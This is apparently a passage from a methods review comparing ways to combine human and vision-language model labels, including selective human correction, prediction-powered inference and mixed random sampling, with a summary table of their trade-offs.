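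Other training methods make similar compromises. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) have people correct only the images on which several vision-language models disagree, so errors that the models share go uncorrected. They then train a classifier on both the corrected labels and the models' answers. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) starts from human labels and never fully replaces them. The method uses a vision-language model's answers to order and weight the training examples, and where the human and model labels differ by one level, it trains on a mixture of both.

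| Method | Human labels required | Corrects an estimate | Helps train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, design-based supervised learning | Random sample with known probabilities | Yes | Not by itself |
| Probabilities with either of these methods | Same sample | Yes, usually more precisely | Not tested by Wang and Li |
| Agreement among three or more labellers | None | Only if their errors are independent | Not designed for it |
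| Human labels for suspicious or disputed images | Images most likely to be wrong | No guarantee | Yes, if the check finds the errors |
| Machine labels as weights on human labels | All training images | Not designed for it | Yes, for noisy human labels |

One set of human labels can both train a model and give a reliable estimate if every image has some chance of being selected for labelling. Baumann and colleagues tested a scheme that uses most of the human labels on texts with a high predicted chance of model error and the remaining 10% on texts chosen at random. With a budget of 100 labels for 500 photographs, the random share gives every photograph at least a 2% chance of selection, so none can have a weight above 50 in the estimate.
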